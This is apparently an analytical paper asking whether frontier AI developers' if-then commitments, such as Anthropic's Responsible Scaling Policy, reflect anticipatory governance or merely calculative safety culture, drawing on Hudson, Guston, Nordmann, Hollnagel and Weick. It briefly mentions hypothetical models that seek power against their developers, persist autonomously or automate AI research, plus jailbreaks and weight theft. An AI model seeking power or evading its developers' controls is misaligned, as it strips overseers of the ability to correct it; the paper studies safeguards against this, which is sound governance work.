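# If-then commitments in frontier AI safety: anticipatory governance or calculative rule-following?

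## The stages of safety culture and the form of an if-then commitment

In an if-then commitment, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer promises that if a future model proves to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay its release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, publish these commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks on the scale of a biological attack or a crippled power grid.

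The frameworks consist largely of listed hazards, thresholds, tests and reports to management. Oil, aviation and other dangerous industries have relied on similar procedures for decades. Researchers who study those industries have asked why these procedures protect some organisations better than others, and much of their answer concerns safety culture, meaning the shared values, beliefs and working habits that shape how an organisation handles danger.

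### From three types of organisation to five stages

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types according to how they treat information. Patrick Hudson reproduced the scheme in *Safety Culture*, a 1999 workshop paper. In a pathological organisation, people hide information, cover up failures and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, managers tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message, and they find that new ideas create problems. A generative organisation looks for information, trains people to bring it, and investigates failures.

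Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University, found three types too few for the oil and gas companies he worked with. Working with Westrum, he added a reactive stage below the bureaucratic one and a proactive stage above it. He also renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative" because people hated to sound bureaucratic, as he recalled in a video seminar transcribed in Safe Work Australia's *Risk and profitability*. The result is the safety culture ladder, and Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* gives each of its five stages a motto.

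| Stage | Hudson's motto | How the organisation handles danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | "who cares as long as we're not caught" | Managers put production first and blame accidents on careless workers. |
| Reactive | "we do a lot every time we have an accident" | Safety gets attention after an accident, and then people wait for the next one. |
| Calculative | "we have systems in place to manage all hazards" | Management systems, procedures and the collection of data drive safety. |
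| Proactive | "we work on the problems that we still find" | People look for problems that have not yet shown themselves and act on them. |
| Generative | "safety is how we do business round here" | Safety is part of everyone's job, and a long run without accidents makes people uneasy. |

Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson published fuller descriptions of the stages in *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture* (2006). They based them on interviews with experienced staff of oil and gas companies, as Hudson and Hudson also record in *Safety Culture Stories* (2021). The ladder therefore rests on what practitioners in one industry had seen at work rather than on a comparison of accident rates between stages. Hudson reported that the descriptions reliably distinguished oil and gas companies from one another, but he later noticed that people scoring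 their own workplace tended to place it closer to where they wanted it to be. He changed the method so that they first chose the description their organisation could reasonably match in 24 months, then looked at the gap between that and its current state.

### Calculative and proactive

An organisation at the calculative stage has become systematic. It ranks its risks, trains its staff and writes procedures, and it uses quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis to justify its safety measures. Hudson thinks that no organisation can skip this stage. He also grants that performance improves a great deal once a company has organised itself this way.

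Hudson criticises the calculative stage as "mechanical application of a management system", with safety still an add-on to the real business. In the oil and gas descriptions, a calculative company produces plenty of graphs and statistics but does not follow up on them. It has many procedures but seldom checks whether anyone knows or uses them, and it believes it is doing well despite signs to the contrary. Hudson's example in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* is the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The 110 staff on board were handing in an average of more than 100 safety cards a day, but this did not help.

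Hudson also classes the calculative organisation's approach as reactive, despite its planning, because it lets past experience determine what it does next. He was blunter in the Safe Work Australia seminar, where he said that the calculative organisation, "by collecting a lot of data is still inherently reactive, is waiting". When Shell was building its safety management system, some people argued that adequate control of hazards made plans for recovery unnecessary. Hudson thought this excessive faith in controls was dangerous at the time, and came to regard it as a sign of a culture that was calculative at best.

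In Hudson's account, proactive organisations deal with problems "before the problems come and attack you" and ask what is coming next. Managers find out for themselves what needs to change. Workers rewrite the procedures they have to follow, and they want enough detail about an accident to understand why it happened. Time and money for improvements are available before anyone gets hurt. These organisations also keep the systems of the calculative stage below. Hudson describes the step up from calculative to proactive as "making what you've got effective", and his proactive company still has supervisors who are obsessed with safety statistics. An organisation's use of metrics and procedures is therefore not evidence that it has stopped at the calculative stage.

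Calculative and proactive organisations differ in what they look for, who looks, and when they act. A calculative organisation looks for the hazards on its register, while a proactive one also looks for whatever its register and procedures have missed. Calculative companies leave the search largely to safety advisers, who collect data and send it upwards, and little comes back down. In proactive companies, line managers search too, and the people who do the dangerous work help decide the remedy. A calculative organisation acts after an incident or a figure has revealed a problem, and sometimes late even then, whereas a proactive one acts on problems that have not yet caused it any harm.

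Few organisations are at a single stage. Hudson distinguishes 18 dimensions of culture for personal safety alone and compares a company's position to a footprint, typically with its heel in the reactive stage, most of its weight in the calculative and its toes in the proactive. A company may also fall back to an earlier stage, commonly because its accident figures improve and managers conclude that they have solved the problem and turn to other things.

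### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them to a general audience in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His worked example was a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a commitment about the same danger and acted on it, so its case shows each part of an if-then commitment in use. It acted under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it has since replaced with a substantially different policy.

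A commitment begins with a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and very few of those would want to. Karnofsky worries that a capable enough model could replace the missing expert and greatly increase the number of people who could succeed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the biosecurity specialists it consulted described the work as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up at one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the danger therefore lies in help given over a long time and many exchanges, and much less in a single fact that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic did not publish the details of its scenarios, to avoid giving anyone ideas.

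The developer uses the scenario to define a trigger, the condition that brings the commitment into force. Anthropic's trigger was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company named this threshold CBRN-3 and gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. It did not specify how much help counts as significant. Karnofsky's example was more specific. He imagined an actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggested that a chance of success above 10 percent might count as substantial.

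Someone then has to test whether a model meets the condition. The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, more cheaply, questions about biology. Most of these substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails one probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. A trigger set low for this reason is an early-warning trigger.

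Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One sign of this was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Another was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the model or find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats its restrictions. They also had to forecast how far the results would improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

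Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Precautionary activation means applying safeguards because a capability cannot be ruled out, without proof that it is present.

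The safeguards that followed make up the company's third AI Safety Level, or ASL-3, in a series loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. One half covers deployment. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read what users type and what Claude answers and block a narrow class of harmful material in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also runs slower checks on past traffic, rewards outsiders who report jailbreaks, and has a procedure for repairing the classifiers within days or weeks. The other half protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can strip out the restrictions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are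 so large, Anthropic hopes this limit will make a theft slow enough to catch.

If the safeguards are not ready when a model needs them, the fallback is delay. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. Anthropic said it could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could not do that, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The company expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

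The last part is the developer's right to revise the commitment. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "living document", and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Revisions have both expanded and narrowed the company's commitments. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In version 2.2, which took effect in the month Opus 4 was released, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Some policies also contain an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if competitors do not match them. Karnofsky had recommended such clauses in his primer, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he pointed out that Anthropic's policy had always included language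 to that effect.

### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic with the first company policy of this kind, in September of that year. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records the main terms. The companies would say at what point a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Karnofsky's primer, which took the term "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper, appeared that September, when only three leading developers had published relatively detailed policies.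 By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy, and four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The most common threat scenarios are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers by law to write, publish and comply with a framework.

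Defenders regard rules that a company writes before a danger exists as anticipatory governance. This means building the capacity to imagine several possible futures for a technology and to act on them while people can still steer it. Critics can see the same scenarios, thresholds, tests and reports as signs of an organisation at the calculative stage, which manages the hazards on its list and waits for its instruments to detect them.

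## The case that if-then commitments are forward-looking

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as an attempt to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written" that could emerge rapidly. When it wrote the first version in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, use computers and take many steps on their own, and each ability had brought new risks. An organisation guided by past experience, like Hudson's calculative one, would have learned little from chat interfaces about the hazards of a model that can operate a computer by itself.

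Karnofsky and METR have made the fullest case for committing in advance, and Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for if-then commitments in *Science* in 2024. The case has four premises. First, evidence of danger may come too late to start preparing. Second, people who disagree about timing can still agree on a response. Third, they will agree more easily before they know whom the rule will disadvantage. Fourth, a public target gets people working on safeguards early.

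### Why commit before the danger exists

Some safeguards take a long time to develop, while a dangerous capability could appear quickly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives examples of such safeguards. Nobody yet knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing nearly everything. Protecting a model's weights from thieves who may have inside help could take years of planning and recruitment. Researchers also lacked a dependable way to detect or control a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes. Protection against the most capable state-level attackers could take a very long time to develop. Anthropic cites a RAND report that rates it as "currently not possible".

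Karnofsky applies this reasoning only to some risks. A developer can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks plausible, so it needs no trigger. Advance commitment also matters less where society can adapt after the first incidents. If criminals used AI for fraud, for example, banks would probably spend more on detecting it before the losses grew too large. Karnofsky therefore looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, from capabilities that might emerge fairly soon.

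He arrived at six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and strengthening the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Two concern cyberattacks: strengthening such a state's operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

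Karnofsky offered these as a sketch and expected further analysis to remove some of them. He noted that developers had published their own thresholds without explaining how they chose them, but he still thought they were right to publish. Developers do not wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before building a more capable model, so he argued that they should not wait for one before planning safeguards. This is a fair reply to a company that wants more time to study the problem, but it does not help decide where a threshold should go. His stronger point, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, is that many different threats call for the same safeguards. Better security for model weights could be useful even against a danger nobody has thought of yet, so a wrong forecast need not waste the work.

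The premise about disagreement is central to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals. METR wanted to appeal both to people who favour a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Suppose one person expects that next year a model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another expects that no model ever will. Both can accept the same rule, because the first expects it to bring in strict safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little beyond the tests. Karnofsky hoped the same approach would improve the argument over open models, whose weights anyone can download. People could discuss which capabilities should rule out a release and how to test for them, instead of disputing whether open models are good or bad.

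METR added that the evaluations must be "sufficiently accurate". Both sides have to trust the same test, or they will argue about measurement instead of timing. Some people will not accept the compromise. In October 2023, METR edited its post after readers worried that it would seem to endorse conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

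Self-interest should also interfere less with a rule that people make early, because before any model has crossed a threshold, nobody knows whose product the rule will delay. This premise is the weakest of the four. So few companies build frontier models that each can guess its products will be among the first delayed, even if it does not know when. A company that agreed to a rule before knowing how much it would be delayed also has to keep to the rule after finding out.

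METR foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead. Its version of the escape clause would let a developer continue if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had tried all other ways to prevent it, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR evidently did not expect early agreement to remove the disadvantage of slowing down.

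The last premise is that a developer that has promised a safeguard has to prepare for it, by deciding which tests and protections to work on first and when it will need them. In Karnofsky's example, a company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years works out how many people it must hire to have the safeguards ready by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to recruit quickly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. Anthropic calls this an internal forcing function, meaning that a public target makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

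Anthropic also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", competing over safeguards as well as capabilities. Once a model reached a threshold, it hoped to show the evidence to competitors and governments and press them to act too. It expected to need their help because some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic later said these hopes had met with mixed success.

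METR intended the policies to give the world practice at making rules based on evaluations. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, outsiders could criticise them, and regulators could later draw on the results and hire the people who had done the work. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks adequately and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky agreed that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

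### Anticipatory governance

The timing problem that Karnofsky and METR describe has been familiar to scholars of technology since 1980, when David Collingridge set out what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", according to a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

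An if-then commitment responds to this dilemma by splitting the decision in two. The developer decides what it would do about a capability before it has a finished product to protect, then waits for evidence before doing it. This is better than having to choose immediately between a costly restriction and none, but it does not make the restriction less costly. By the time the test result arrives, the company may have spent heavily on the model and have customers waiting for it, and a voluntary promise does not remove those pressures.

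Collingridge's own remedies included making decisions that people could correct if they turned out badly and keeping options open. A promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous model follows this advice, because publication cannot be undone. Collingridge was also wary of relying on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on such units, and if-then commitments do not change that.

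Anticipatory governance developed from similar concerns. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how a centre at Arizona State University tried to practise it on nanotechnology. Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction, tracing the word to the Latin for taking possession beforehand and linking it to "capacity". He also wants governance to use measures between "doing" and "banning", such as licences, liability, testing regimes and codes of conduct. If-then commitments belong in this middle ground. Guston's version requires foresight, engagement and integration.

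Foresight means considering several plausible futures instead of pursuing a single predicted one. The Arizona centre held a workshop with scientists who were developing a tabletop device to find signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared. The scientists changed the focus of their research as a result. Frontier developers also imagine events that have not happened and let these scenarios influence what they test and build. Their foresight is narrower than Guston's because a threshold must be based on a scenario specific enough to test, and because the frameworks deal only with catastrophes. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of its weapons scenarios secret, but the secrecy prevents most people from discussing them.

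Integration means that social scientists and humanities scholars work closely with scientists and engineers. One project trained ten doctoral students and coordinated twenty studies in laboratories across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the scientists became more aware of the choices they were making and changed some of their laboratory practices. If-then commitments achieve part of this with different experts. Biosecurity specialists advise on the scenarios, and a test result can delay a release, so their knowledge has more influence than that of an observer in a laboratory. But the specialists mostly answer questions the developer has already framed, whereas Guston asks for a partnership in which neither discipline merely serves the other.

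Engagement is the largest gap. In spring 2008 the Arizona centre ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which ordinary people at six locations in the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston concluded that a representative group of citizens could reach discerning judgments about an emerging technology. He acknowledged concerns about the online part and the demands on participants, and he did not know who would run such a forum to influence policy directly.

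If-then commitments do not require even this much. METR asked developers to let interested parties check that they were keeping their promises and to allow third-party criticism. At Seoul, companies promised to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". These measures give experts and officials a chance to influence a framework, but they do not give the public a part in deciding how much risk is tolerable. Karnofsky accepts that public input will be important, because someone has to make a value judgment about which possible catastrophes justify costly safeguards. His own figure of $100 billion is one such judgment, and Anthropic made another when it set its threshold at "significant" help with a weapon.

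Defenders can answer that companies could act quickly and that public deliberation can follow when governments write laws. METR's plan allows for this, and METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. But METR also expected regulators to start from the companies' existing practices, so the public would join the discussion after others had chosen many of the categories and tests. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), a later article by Guston, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity "extended through society". Under a voluntary framework, most of that capacity is inside the company. Guston also thinks the three activities work only together, because citizens need scenarios to discuss and laboratories need to learn what citizens value.

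Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's 2013 framework for responsible innovation has four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Anticipation and inclusion overlap with Guston's foresight and engagement, so if-then commitments do about as well on them as on Guston's. They do better on responsiveness, the ability to change direction as circumstances and public values change, because their purpose is to make a developer change course when a test gives a worrying result. Anthropic also said in its 2023 announcement that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. But the commitments are responsive mainly to test results and the company's own experience, and much less to what the public wants.

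Reflexivity means that the people who fund, regulate and carry out research examine their own assumptions and purposes. Anthropic did some of this when it published an assessment of which hopes for its policy had failed. For Genus and Stirling, however, reflexivity has to go beyond private self-questioning and be a public practice. They worry that responsible innovation can focus more on implementing a path that powerful interests have already chosen than on choosing the path. If-then commitments are open to this criticism because they specify the conditions under which a developer may go on building more capable models, but treat the decision to build them as already made.

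### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, doubts that people should try to govern imagined futures at all. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a habit he found in the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. Along the way they drop the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

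Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann thinks this kind of reasoning is credulous. He also objects that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way.

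One argument Nordmann criticized came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that it was a big assumption that the world would have no human-level AI in 2050, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not sufficient reason to take it seriously. Bostrom's inference is still unsound, even though the possibility he described looks much less remote now that developers test their models for the ability to automate AI research, because the same reasoning would justify equal concern about technologies that never arrive.

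An if-then commitment, at least as Karnofsky and METR describe it, avoids the basic error. It keeps the "if", because the costly safeguards are not required until tests give some reason to think that the condition is met or nearly met. It also directs attention to the present. Nordmann had no objection to the statement that the Netherlands will be submerged within decades if warming trends continue, because it led people to ask whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. In his view, foreshortening the conditional means skipping those questions about present conditions. A capability evaluation addresses one of them for a model that already exists.

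Precautionary activation brings back part of the objection. Nordmann complained that Bostrom and his co-author Toby Ord had reversed the burden of proof on human enhancement, so that sceptics had to justify themselves. Anthropic's rule for precautionary activation deliberately makes a similar reversal, placing the burden on the developer. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a developer that read such a rule strictly would have to apply the safeguards to every model. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had test results as well as the bare possibility of a dangerous capability. The reversal is reasonable when evidence of this kind prompts it, but Nordmann's criticism would apply without such evidence.

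The premise about early preparation is harder to defend. A commitment can avoid Nordmann's objection by having no effect until its condition is met, but it works as a forcing function only if people act before then. A company that hires security staff because it expects a dangerous model in three years is already spending money and attention on a forecast. Defenders therefore also need to argue that the danger is likely enough, or would be severe enough, to justify preparing now. Karnofsky's damage figures are a start on that argument, but he admits that estimates of likelihood will depend heavily on judgment.

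In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann accepts preparation for familiar kinds of accident. He points out that firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant and that pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They can do this without knowledge of the future because versions of these events have happened before. He contrasts such accidents, which belong to "the world as we know it", with a future so changed by new technology that its people would have different values. He argues that nobody can anticipate that world, and that trying to do so can make people miss what is in front of them. He cites fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers while they were watching for new energy technologies.

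Among Karnofsky's candidates, Nordmann's distinction supports commitments on biological weapons more clearly than it supports detailed plans for what would follow automated AI research. Terrorists have tried to make biological weapons before, and human experts can already advise a novice, so a model that did the same would extend a known danger. Karnofsky mostly kept to abilities that some humans already have, partly to avoid speculative scenarios. Automated research is a harder case. A developer can test whether a model does the work of a human researcher, but a rapid acceleration of research could lead to the kind of transformed world that Nordmann thinks nobody can anticipate.

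Guston rejected Nordmann's restriction. He warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help today's injustices continue, and he saw the effort to imagine futures as an exercise of freedom. Nordmann thought this effort could make people less free, because those who treat the future as something to brace for become recipients of whatever technology brings.

This matters for if-then commitments because the developer helps make the condition come true. A company that promises safeguards in case a model can help with a weapon is also training that model, whereas firefighters do not build the aeroplane they train for. However, METR's post suggests that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a capability, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would require protections far beyond anything available.

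## The case that if-then commitments are calculative

No critic appears to have called frontier safety frameworks "calculative" in print. This reading comes from applying Hudson's descriptions of the middle stage of his ladder to what the frameworks require people to do. It also draws support from safety research on air traffic control, aircraft carriers and banks.

### How a rule about the future becomes a way of waiting

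A framework starts from a list of hazards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards set out procedures an organisation can use to find its own risks, rather than listing risks for it. The frameworks tend to name the risks and give little detail about how the company found them or would find others.

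OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses hazards. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. On a strict reading, a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to measure does not qualify. Meta's conditions are almost the same but leave out measurability, so if-then commitments don't have to include that restriction.

The developer then gives each hazard a threshold, tests and a planned response. Meta, for example, uses its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Staff can comply with the framework by running the tests on schedule and comparing the results with the thresholds. Little in a typical framework requires anyone to look for other dangers between rounds of tests.

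Hudson thought that a calculative organisation is still waiting, despite all the data it collects. A developer that used its framework this way would be waiting for a test result. Although its rule would concern the future, its staff would have needed to think about the future only when they wrote it.

Defenders can point out that the lists change. METR counts periodic updating among the common elements of these policies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication in 2025. Meta also uses threat modelling and workshops with outside experts to identify emerging risks. If-then commitments therefore don't prevent a company from looking further. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often describe their methods for finding risks only in general terms, or not at all.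 Companies often cite red-teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its faults, as a way to uncover new risks, but they also use it to test safeguards against known ones. A threshold usually comes with tests and a decision that someone has to make. The search for risks the thresholds miss has much less of this structure, so a busy company is likely to put it off.

### Monitoring and anticipating

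Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working under both expected and unexpected conditions. His *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010) lists four abilities that such an organisation needs: responding to what is happening, monitoring for near-term threats, anticipating developments further off, and learning from experience.

Monitoring depends on indicators, so people have to decide what to watch, establish that it reliably precedes the event they fear, and know how to interpret a change. Anticipating means considering events beyond the range of current operations, such as a new technology or law. Hollnagel thinks this "goes beyond conventional risk assessment" and takes a willingness to bet on new ways of thinking. In slides from the same year, Hollnagel (2010) described monitoring as "knowing what to look for" and anticipating as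 "finding out and knowing what to expect".

On this account, a capability threshold belongs to monitoring because the developer already knows to look for it. An early-warning trigger also belongs there because it applies the same kind of indicator at a lower level.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, makes a similar distinction in a white paper, *The Systemic Potentials Management*. Strong signals are information that an organisation has defined beforehand as necessary for managing safety. People notice them because they know they must, which the paper links to the principle "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Weak signals fall outside that definition. In late 2011 EUROCONTROL began a project with the German air navigation provider and several universities to learn which weak signals operators rely on in practice. For an AI developer, a high score on a test of weapons knowledge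 would be a strong signal. An engineer's impression that a model behaved oddly in some unrelated task would be a weak one, and it would not count towards any threshold. Some frameworks set up reporting channels, but mainly for serious incidents and policy breaches.

But Hollnagel's distinction supports only part of the calculative reading. He expects monitoring to deal with threats "before they become real", and he rules out lagging indicators, which are available only after the fact. A developer that adds safeguards as a model approaches a threshold is therefore doing more than waiting, at least for the hazards on its list. It also had to anticipate those hazards to list them. Hollnagel believes few organisations make a sustained effort to monitor and very few put serious effort into anticipating, so a company that only monitors well is already unusual.

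The frameworks meet his conditions for good monitoring less well. He warns that people who do not understand well how their organisation works often choose "leading" indicators by association or spurious correlation. People who do not understand their models well could do the same. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom justify their thresholds or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without such an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a test detects a precursor of the harm or only something the company can measure. The frameworks do improve on general standards in one respect. Microsoft first looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and assesses the capability more deeply if it finds them, a mechanism that general standards rarely include.

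Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which perform consistently where an error could be disastrous. One habit they recommend from these organisations is a "reluctance to simplify interpretations". People examine each event afresh, look for evidence against their first impression, and resist explaining away what does not fit their expectations. An if-then commitment is a response planned in advance, and in *Managing the Unexpected*, an article for managers, Weick and Sutcliffe warn that such planning discourages this habit. People stop treating each event as unique and try to make "the solution fit the problem rather than vice versa".

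The 2015 edition of their book, which has the same title, opens with Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) recount that some borrowers began to miss mortgage payments while still paying their credit cards, a reversal of the usual priorities. A bank that tracked only total arrears could have counted every missed payment without noticing the reversal. Weick and Sutcliffe add that such signals become easier to detect over time but harder to remedy.

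The same case also supports the defenders, because a routine check had found serious trouble five years before the bank failed. In the summer of 2003 the compliance department reviewed 270 loans from the bank's subprime lender and judged 40 percent unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank went on expanding its risky lending. Later, when the chief risk officer warned that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank, the chief executive replied, "I don't like to hear bad news", and walked out. A rule to stop lending once a set share of loans failed review might not have saved the bank, but it would have made the result harder to ignore, because people can explain away a bad result more easily when nobody has decided beforehand what counts as one.

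### What the frameworks' critics object to

Simeon Campos published a detailed critique, *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023), about a month after Anthropic's first policy appeared. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and he describes a sequence that most of those standards share. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then identifies the risks, assesses them, reduces any that are too high, monitors the result, and reports to the people affected. Campos puts capability evaluations under monitoring, as Hollnagel's scheme would. He objected that developers were using them in place of a risk assessment.

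Campos objected first to the lack of numbers. Anthropic's original policy called it "unlikely" that a model at its ASL-3 level could persist in the real world on its own. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, and doubted that the company could demonstrate a chance as low as one in a thousand. By comparison, American regulators require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 years. He also questioned METR's example of a biological weapons threshold, a model that would make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective as specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only 10 percent of them, and argued that nobody could answer without first stating how much risk was tolerable.

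His second objection was that the policies had no process for making the list of risks comprehensive. He cited Chernobyl, where engineers had not thought the accident possible, and noted that the policies did not seem to cover dangers from combinations of capabilities. He also criticized the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", arguing that every developer considers itself one of the responsible ones.

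*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a related case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the essay without adopting its views. The essay compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful traveller avoids the mines that a detector finds, improves the detector, and takes precautions against mines it cannot yet find. Of the five frameworks the essay reviews, most attempted the first step, some made a start on the second, and the third was largely absent.

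Their best example is persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidates. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues answer that a poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. They welcomed OpenAI's promise, in its 2023 framework, to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge", but thought that a company also needs some protection before it has identified the danger.

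Capabilities also tend to rise together. A model that crosses a threshold on the list may have crossed another that nobody thought to include, and safeguards designed for the first may do nothing about the second. Karnofsky's point that different threats call for the same safeguards is a partial answer. Good security for model weights helps against any danger that begins with theft, but not against dangers from the developer's own use of the model.

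The two parts of the critics' remedy belong at different stages of Hudson's ladder. The first, allowing for hazards that nobody has identified, is close to what he calls proactive. The petroleum industry has a procedure for part of this. According to Collman and colleagues, it separates "known" risks, which the organisation has documented, from "unknown" ones, which the organisation did not expect even if one of its employees did. Investigations of accidents and near misses are supposed to turn unknown risks into known ones. The second part calls for more calculation, because it requires estimating the total risk, including the risk from unidentified dangers, and stating how much is acceptable.

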